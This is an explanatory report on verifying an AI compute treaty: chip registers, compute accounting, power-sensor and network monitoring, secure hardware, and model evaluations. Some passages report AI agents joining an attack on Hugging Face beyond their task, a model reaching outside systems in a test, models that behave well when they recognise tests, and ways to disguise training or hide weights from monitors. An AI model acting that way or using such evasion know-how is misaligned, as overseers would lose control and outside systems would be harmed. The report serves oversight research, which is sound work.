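If the estimate of 450,000 is right, China received 15 times as many smuggled chips as the project in the first calculation needs. The chips are probably divided among many buyers, so no single developer necessarily has enough. The smuggling would still complicate an agreement, because China would have to declare chips it was not supposed to have. Negotiators might have to promise that owners could keep the chips or receive compensation. The draft treaty includes payments for owners who move their chips to monitored sites.

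### American law and Nvidia's software

The United States has moved towards chip tracking to enforce its own export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory system for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law, though it had not by early December.

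Even then, American companies might not have to locate their chips remotely. The bill would also accept site inspections or statements from the companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which method to require. The committee's text gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and refers to "periodic" site audits, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a blog post by Rehman, who has no legal experience. Rehman argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, so that owners cannot hide evidence first.

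Companies have disputed whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told lawmakers in March that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

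Later that month Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use its own tracking software, which makes the claim of infeasibility less convincing. Nvidia had presented the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional way for data centres to monitor the health of their chips, but it can also verify a chip's location and identity. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will make it compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, and will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. According to Voltgrid News, the company gave no start date.

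The software monitors more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. It works with three generations of Nvidia chips, but according to Nvidia's technical description, the cryptographic check of a chip's identity is available only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes a TechCrunch report that the software does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips on its own. A smuggler has no reason to install it, but it can help an honest company prove that it still has its chips, so that officials can concentrate on buyers who cannot do so.

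Other measures rely on licences and whistleblowers rather than software. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. A dealer with customers in Malaysia told Martin that honest buyers now face more checks. In May the Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected from chip smugglers, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, but the House still had to approve it.

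These measures would provide only part of what an international agreement needs. The Chip Security Act applies to chips that leave the United States. It doesn't cover the chips that stay there, which provide most of the world's AI compute, or the chips China makes for itself. Chinese leaders would also have little reason to trust software that an American company developed and uses to help American export officials. They might accept a similar method if both countries could examine the software and see the results.

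### Small sites and consumer hardware

A ban on large training projects would give cheats a reason to avoid large data centres. Thirty sites with 1,000 chips each could together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 96 days if they worked as efficiently as one large site. Sending data between them would slow the training, but researchers are finding ways to reduce how much data distant chips have to exchange. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with around 5,000 chips could be linked in this way, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small ones. They see this as a reason to track chips from the factory, because a register would show that 30,000 chips were missing even if nobody could find the sites.

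A register of data-centre chips would leave out gaming graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude such consumer hardware from their analysis and say further study is needed on whether it could be used to break an agreement. If each card did a tenth as much useful work as a data-centre chip, a developer would need 300,000 of them to match the 30,000-chip project. Connecting that many would be difficult, but a register of every card would have to track millions of private owners.

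### When the same capability needs less compute

Compute thresholds also become less reliable as algorithms improve. Better training methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so in a few years a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP may be as dangerous as one trained with more than that today.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how quickly this happens, but an example shows why the rate matters. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous capability halves every year, and a developer now needs 30,000 chips for 96 days to reach it. After about 19 months, 10,000 chips could reach it in the same time, and a site of that size is near the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. After just under five years, 1,000 chips would be enough. If the compute needed halved every six months instead, this would take about two and a half years. Faster chips would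 shrink the site further.

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but they would then have many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 MW. Most of the additional sites would have nothing to do with frontier AI. The draft treaty would instead try to slow the decline by restricting research into better algorithms, but inspectors would find that research much harder to monitor than a building full of chips.

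## Checking what the chips are used for

A developer can train a forbidden model on declared chips in a building that inspectors have visited. To rule this out, inspectors have to check that the declared workloads are real and that they account for nearly all of the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". Inspectors don't need to know exactly what the remaining chip-hours were used for if there are too few of them for a violation.

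The amount of computing that inspectors leave unaccounted for depends on the size of the site. In 30 days, 20,000 chips can do 14.4 million chip-hours of work. If inspectors confirm how 95% of those chip-hours were used, 720,000 remain unaccounted for. At the previous section's rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, a developer could perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP if the gap recurred every month. With a million chips, the same 5% gap would be enough in about two months.

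Inspectors could determine what the chips are used for by reading the code, training data and model weights, but this would expose secrets, and the risk of exposing them makes inspection hard to accept. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that reveal whether a workload matches its declaration and very little else.

### Shavit's scheme

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, designed a scheme for checking large training runs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different code, and nobody can work out the file from the code, so a developer can commit itself to a file without revealing it. The scheme has six steps:

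1. At random times, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The developer stores this snapshot, and the chip stores its hash.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run. The record contains the training data in the order of use, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals. Inspectors receive only the hashes of these files.
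3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register, confirm the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For every snapshot, the developer has to identify the training run it came from. It then takes the record to a computing site that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks.
5. Computers at the site confirm that the files match the hashes. They load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next checkpoint and compare the result with the developer's. They do this for only a few stretches, because repeating all of them would cost as much as the original training.
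6. If the record passes, the computers test it against the agreed rule, such as a limit on total compute or a ban on certain training data. The inspectors learn the result but never see the data.

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so each snapshot contains only a piece of it. But that piece consists of millions or billions of numbers that depend on the whole course of training, and a different run would almost certainly not produce the same numbers. In Shavit's examples, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, the 30,000-chip, 96-day project in the previous section would leave about 288,000 snapshots, and inspectors would need to find only one that the developer could not explain.

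Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check enough chips to have a 90% chance of catching any training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. The IAEA had 280 inspectors at the time. He assumed 10 million chips worldwide, about half as many as Epoch AI has since counted, so the work would now take more people.

The checks would also place some burden on developers. A pause on one chip can hold up all the others in the same training run, and a single checkpoint can take up terabytes of storage. Developers would have to keep records even of small runs, because a snapshot doesn't show the size of the run it came from. Shavit doesn't give a total cost, but he expects developers to accept a 1% increase much more readily than a 20% one.

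He presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve, and several remain unsolved. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware can't easily distinguish from AI work. The hardest problem is that nobody has proved the checks would catch every false training record a well-funded state could produce. The inspectors have one advantage, which is that the developer must commit to a record before it knows which tests they will use.

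### Tests of training records

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) then tested a way to check training records without repeating the training. Their method relies on the fact that a model temporarily fits the data it has just seen better than other data. If a record is honest, each checkpoint should fit the data used immediately before it unusually well. Inspectors can look for this pattern at every checkpoint using only 1% of the training data.

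Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then simulated false training records. Their methods caught every kind of forgery known from earlier research. In 20 repetitions, the methods also consistently distinguished honest stretches of training from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

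The new checks used 1.3% as much compute as the training. If that proportion held for the 30,000-chip project, a site with about 390 chips could do the checking in the same 96 days, though repeating suspicious stretches of training would take more compute. A verifier for a frontier project would therefore need a substantial computing site, but one much smaller than the developer's.

The test can miss small amounts of undeclared data. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows the training data in advance. This gap is serious because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning in post-training. The experiments used models with at most a billion weights, although the pattern became clearer as the models got larger.

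### Checking a model's answers

Many data centres will declare that they use their chips only to answer users' requests. Inspectors can test this claim by checking whether the declared model produced the answers. A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the operator uses an agreed seed, a trusted copy of the model should choose almost the same tokens.

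Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DiFR* on three open-weight models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. In honest set-ups, more than 98% of the tokens matched. The researchers then altered the models, for example by storing the weights in a cruder form that takes less memory. The test detected the cruder weights within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The researchers set the threshold so that no more than 1% of honest batches raised an alarm.

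The check requires no extra computation from the operator. It also takes the verifier less computing time than producing the answers did, because a computer can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. On the largest model, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect the smallest changes when the operator and the verifier used different types of chip.

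Karvonen and colleagues had in mind customers who want to be sure they are getting the model they paid for. An arms-control inspector would need to know more, because genuine answers do not show how many chips produced them. The operator could declare 20,000 chips for a job that needed 15,000. Inspectors would have to estimate how much work the answers required and compare it with the chips' total capacity.

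The verifier also needs a copy of the model, which many developers would refuse to hand over. In principle, a cryptographic proof could confirm that a text came from a certain model while keeping the model secret. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove one token from a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

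### Measuring electricity

A chip draws different amounts of power for different workloads, and inspectors can measure that power without seeing any code or data. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to identify workloads this way if a state was trying to deceive the inspectors. Two experiments in 2026 give some reason for optimism.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other conditions, including an idle chip. Their program distinguished training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip updates the model's weights, which it doesn't do when answering requests.

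Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways. For three of these, the program caught at least 99% of the recordings, even though it had no examples of that disguise. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they had added the rule to deal with that disguise, so the figure may be a poor guide to how well the program would catch disguises nobody has thought of yet. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would make cheating less attractive even if it went unnoticed.

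Chips also have built-in sensors. In another 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari used readings from these sensors to identify training with about 98% accuracy. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them. An external sensor avoids this problem, although someone has to install and guard it.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a monitor from recordings of an H200 chip doing only permitted work, with no examples of training. The monitor flagged anything that looked different from those recordings. Scher and Thiergart had suggested this kind of check, which requires inspectors to have temporary access to the operator's chips. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test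 it detected all 188 hidden episodes, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip, but at that rate a site with 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raised alarms together, as they would in a large training run, but Kimpson tested only one chip, running a small model with 168 million weights.

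The method also depends on the original recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on almost the whole time the chip was idle, so inspectors would have known something was wrong. But if the recordings were corrupted, the monitor could fail to raise an alarm during hidden training. Inspectors can expose some of these failures by running a known training job and checking whether the monitor reacts. Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who studied it and adapted to it, as a state probably would.

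### Network traffic and connection limits

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data. Baker and colleagues suggest placing devices called network taps on the connections to copy this traffic, so that a computer can check whether it fits the declared workload. This would reveal far more than a power reading. But the copied data could include the developer's secrets, so the analysis would have to be done at a trusted site. Researchers still have to work out how to use the traffic to show that a group of chips ran only the declared workload.

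A less ambitious design taps the link between the data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that would record everything passing through this link for later checks. Inspectors would have far fewer connections to guard, but they would see only what entered and left the building.

Inspectors could limit the connections instead of analysing them, an approach Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising. They give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. Text can leave the group, but the updates that groups would have to exchange to train a large model together are too big to send over the slow connection.

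Suppose the group of 128 chips has an outside connection that carries one megabyte a second. If the chips generate 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, the text uses less than half of that capacity. Sending an update to a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take about 23 days. Working alone, the chips would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

To enforce limits on communication between chips, inspectors would have to examine the cables and watch for new ones. They would not need access to code or data, so a government might accept the limits even at a sensitive site. According to Scher and Thiergart, the limits would need only minor changes to existing technology. They would become less reliable as researchers found ways to train models with less communication, and they would hinder legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

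Monitoring a data centre's output could also help to stop model weights from leaving it. Scher and Thiergart want to prevent this because inspectors cannot watch a copy if they do not know where it is. A thief who controlled the computers could hide weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used the agreed-seed check against this. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the amount of information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. By their estimate, a theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days. The false-alarm rate is given as below 1% in the paper's summary but as 0.01% later on, and the difference would matter a great deal to a service with millions of users.

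### Secure hardware

A chip could also report on its own work. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved control software. This software can then use a secret key to sign a statement that a certain program ran on certain data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties combine encrypted information that neither can read. Both parties examine the program before the chip runs it, and only the agreed result comes out.

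If such features were secure, they would solve most of the problem. Inspectors could use signed statements to trace a model from its training data to its answers, and would not have to infer anything from power use or network traffic. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing. In a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used the technology to evaluate a model confidentially.

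Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own security technologies and those of its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a fault in a finished chip's hardware, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips. Rival states would also have to trust each other's chip designers.

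A separate secure processor beside each AI chip would avoid some of these difficulties, because engineers could design it for security alone. One proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), would put the processor and the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with the enclosure. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared workload or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

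Some hardware designs would block forbidden work. This would stop a violation immediately, but whoever controlled the approvals could also shut down a rival's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. States that feared sabotage might prefer hardware that only reports violations.

### Sites that both sides trust

Shavit's scheme needs a neutral place to repeat parts of the training, and analysing copied network traffic needs one too. The place would be a small computing site with no outside connection, which both governments could inspect and guard. The developer would bring in its files, the computers would run a program that both sides had read, and only a short answer would leave the site. An answer of "pass" or "fail" can't carry much secret information.

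Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The two governments would have to trust the same chips, although each might suspect the other of having altered them before delivery. The site would also need hardware similar to the developer's, because different chips give slightly different results. Even then, repeating the training exactly is impossible, so the parties would have to agree in advance how large a difference to tolerate. A false record could pass if the margin were too wide, and honest developers would fail if it were too narrow.

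A company might accept these conditions for a commercial model, but a defence ministry would be much less likely to bring in a model trained on intelligence reports, even if its own soldiers helped guard the site. Connection limits and power sensors are more realistic for military data centres because they don't access the data, though power readings can still show when a site is busy.

### How far each method has got

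The table compares the methods, together with interviews and whistleblowing, which need no new technology.

| Method | What it checks | Intrusiveness | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and training records | Whether the training matches the developer's record | High: firmware on every chip, and secret files taken to a trusted site | Complete scheme only on paper; parts tested on small models | A false record might pass; reinforcement learning not covered |
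| Checking answers | Whether the declared model wrote the declared text | Medium: the verifier needs a copy of the model | Working software, tested on models with up to 30 billion weights | Does not show what spare chips are doing |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip is training | Low: no code or data, but equipment in the building | Tested on single chips | New disguises; false alarms at large sites |
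| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared workload | High: copies may contain secrets | Only on paper | No proven way to analyse the traffic |
| Connection limits | Whether groups of chips could train together | Low: inspectors examine cables and equipment | Only on paper, but close to existing technology | Training methods that need less communication |
| Security features in AI chips | Which program, data and model a chip used | Low, if the features are secure | On sale; used in a pilot for evaluations | Skilled attackers can probably defeat them |
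| Separate secure processors | Whether a chip's memory fits its declaration | Medium: a device attached to each chip | Design stage | Must survive attacks by an owner with physical access |
| Jointly trusted sites | Secret files, on behalf of both sides | Medium: files leave the developer, but only results leave the site | Only on paper for rival states | Both sides must trust the same hardware |
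| Interviews and whistleblowing | Any violation that staff know about | Medium: inspectors question employees | Could start now | Staff may be loyal or afraid |

None of the experiments described here involved thousands of chips or a government trying to deceive the inspectors. Ordinary site visits could start now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. An early agreement would therefore probably have to rely on visits, interviews and perhaps connection limits, with more technical checks added as they are shown to work.

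### Why several layers help, and when they fail together

Because every verification method has a weakness, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They describe six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. In a full system, each layer would cover both declared and undeclared activities, so it could reveal a violation even if the other five failed.

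Suppose three layers each have a 30% chance of missing a violation. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. If there is also a 10% chance that a shared fault disables all three, the chance of missing the violation rises to about 12%, and better sensors would not bring it below 10%. Once a few good layers exist, removing a shared fault may therefore be more useful than adding another layer.

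The six layers are not fully independent. In Baker and colleagues' plans, network taps and power sensors both rely on trusted computing sites for analysis, so a state that secretly controlled such a site could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews fail if the few people who know about a violation are loyal to the government or fear for their families. A hidden data centre would also escape taps and sensors fitted only at declared sites. Foreign intelligence agencies might still find it, because they do not need the inspected country's cooperation, but they are often unwilling to show other countries their evidence.

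Adding layers also increases the number of false alarms. If three independent layers each had a 2% chance of wrongly accusing a compliant country in a year, the chance of at least one false accusation would be about 6%. Baker and colleagues recommend responding to unclear findings in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site or request more intrusive checks there. They would demand a temporary shutdown of the chips or impose partial penalties only later. This gives an honest country a chance to clear its name, but it also gives more time to a dishonest country.

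### Research and funding

Most of the unfinished work is research that governments could pay for before they agree on any treaty. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress make verification one of the seven areas in their 2026 recommendations to the US government. They want to speed up technologies that would let "mutually distrustful parties" make agreements. They chose policies that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the most serious risks proved unlikely. Verification research meets this test well because the same tools can help companies protect their models from theft and help customers check what they are buying.

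In 2025 Baker and colleagues called for AI security institutes, charities and defence research agencies to fund research, for pilot projects with companies, and for experts to try to break each proposal. Some of this has begun on a small scale. The British agency ARIA commissioned a 2025 report on FlexHEG devices. The engineering company Amodo Design hosts the H200 chip and measuring equipment that both power studies used. Pivotal Research supported Gargiulo and Kulp's work. Both studies' recordings are public, so other researchers can look for disguises that the detectors miss. Karvonen and colleagues have released their software for checking answers, and people can already use it to test companies that run open-weight models.

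Money alone may not be enough to finish the work quickly. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research and development. They thought work on secure processors and jointly trusted sites in particular had to start early. If governments wait for a treaty before starting this work, they might have to enforce the treaty for its first few years with little more than visits and interviews.

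## Inspecting models and their developers

Inspectors have to test a model to find out whether it could break into a hospital's network, or whether it might do so without instructions. They could not learn this even from a full account of the chip-hours used in a data centre. For some questions, they also need access to the developer's records and staff.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
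|---|---|---|
| Questions to the finished model | The product gives dangerous help or behaves badly | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | The model has a dangerous ability | Whether it would use the ability on its own initiative |
| The model's internal workings | Some of the reasons for its behaviour | Much of what happens inside, which nobody can yet interpret |
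| Training records | How a behaviour arose and how often it occurred before | What staff knew about it and did in response |
| Staff interviews | Whether the company follows its own procedures | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to mention |
| Protected reports by employees | A problem that inspectors did not know to ask about | Whether one person's account is accurate |

A model whose safeguards make it refuse to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, which matters if a thief copies the weights or a user finds a way around the refusal. Evaluators therefore ask for versions without safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR needed such a version even to analyse evidence about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's cyber filters interfered with the analysis.

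Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This reasoning can help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate violation. In July, for instance, OpenAI's agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their task. A list of their actions would not have revealed that recognition. However, a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what influenced its behaviour.

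A developer's argument that its model is safe can have weaknesses that no test of the model would expose. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks of automating AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. For an earlier review, METR had used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

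Inspectors can also test how well a company watches its own models. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

### Why a clean test proves little

One success shows that a model can do something, but evaluators need many failures to show that success is unlikely. If a model tries 299 times to break into a copy of a company's network and always fails, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the chip samples. But someone who launched 10,000 such agents could still have almost 100 successes. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 failures and no successes. Launching this many agents is realistic,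 since OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the July tests.

Those figures apply only to the conditions of the test. The same model might succeed with better instructions, more computing time or a new tool. A model can also fail because the test is faulty. ExploitGym, the set of cyber tasks that OpenAI's agents were attempting in July, unintentionally included some that were impossible.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to use test results to learn much about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, adds that results become less reliable when evaluators test groups of agents instead of a single model, because more things can vary.

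A clean result is even less informative if the model can recognise tests. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model would steal passwords, and that a model that would steal them does so in 90% of the tests it mistakes for real work. If it never recognises a test, one clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If it recognises tests 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, one clean result lowers the chance only to about 17%. Repeating the test would help little if the model picked up on the same clues each time.

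Tests can also produce the opposite error and make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack systems it would otherwise leave alone. In the tests in which Claude reached outside systems, Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Evaluators can reduce both errors by comparing test results with records of the model's behavior in ordinary use, but only the developer has those records.

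### Joint tests by AI institutes

If two countries' inspectors got different results from the same model, a government could dismiss whichever result it disliked. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has run three joint exercises to develop common methods.

Before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot, which the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes as a "proof-of-concept". They tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 model on academic knowledge, false answers about a supplied text, and performance in several languages. Small differences in method between laboratories affected the results, as did techniques for making the model run more efficiently. To compare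 findings, inspectors therefore have to agree on the questions, the exact version of the model, and how to run it.

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, introduces the next exercise, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led. The institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The human reviewers and the AI model that graded the answers sometimes disagreed, so some of the apparent differences between languages could come from the grading or the translation.

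In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The institutes were mainly trying to learn how to test agents, so the exercise does not reliably rank models.

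The network's members are on fairly good terms with one another and do not include China. The first two exercises also used models that anyone could download. The institutes have made progress on comparing results, but they have not had to get a secret model from a reluctant developer.

### Britain's access to American models

The British institute had better access than most public evaluators. By May 2026 it had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while EU officials were still discussing access with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a committee of MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at its release, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold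 new AI models* reports. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the institute their newest models until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". The models reportedly included Claude Opus 5.5. METR, which is based in the United States, published its own pre-release evaluation of that model on launch day, so the institute's nationality evidently mattered more than its expertise.

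On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the change the next day. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he was confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models, but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

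A British law requiring tests before sale would have solved only part of the problem, because Washington could still forbid the developers to comply.

### What the European Commission can demand

In May 2026 the European Commission also depended on developers' goodwill for access to models. OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had made no such offer for Mythos after four or five meetings. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office gained the power to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

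Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require information from providers of general-purpose models, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also do so to investigate serious EU-wide risks, and it can appoint independent experts and demand access to source code. Evaluation matters because companies write their own answers to information requests. In extreme cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

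The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. They went to more than 30 companies and covered safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). But Mondaq says that these were companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and that the Commission did not name the companies it asked about safety. So the number is a poor guide to how many developers face questions about dangerous models. Some requests went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

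On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said both companies had filed the incident reports the AI Act requires, but that officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The officials wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

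Anthropic's record supports her last point. One of its models reached outside systems during a test in January, but the company discovered this only in August, after it began searching about 481 million transcripts. Even with a duty to report incidents, a developer cannot report one it has not noticed. An inspector with access to the records could look for such cases independently.

When Virkkunen spoke in November, the Commission was still asking questions, though she said it could open investigations. It is building secure environments so that it can test advanced models itself. Its legal position is strongest for models that companies offer in the EU, and would be much weaker for a model that an American developer used only inside its own offices.

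### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman matched the promise. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed agreements, but on different terms. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. The METR terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the Apollo terms.

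| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI chooses material to fit the agreed questions |
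| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

METR's terms are better than those the companies first wanted. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

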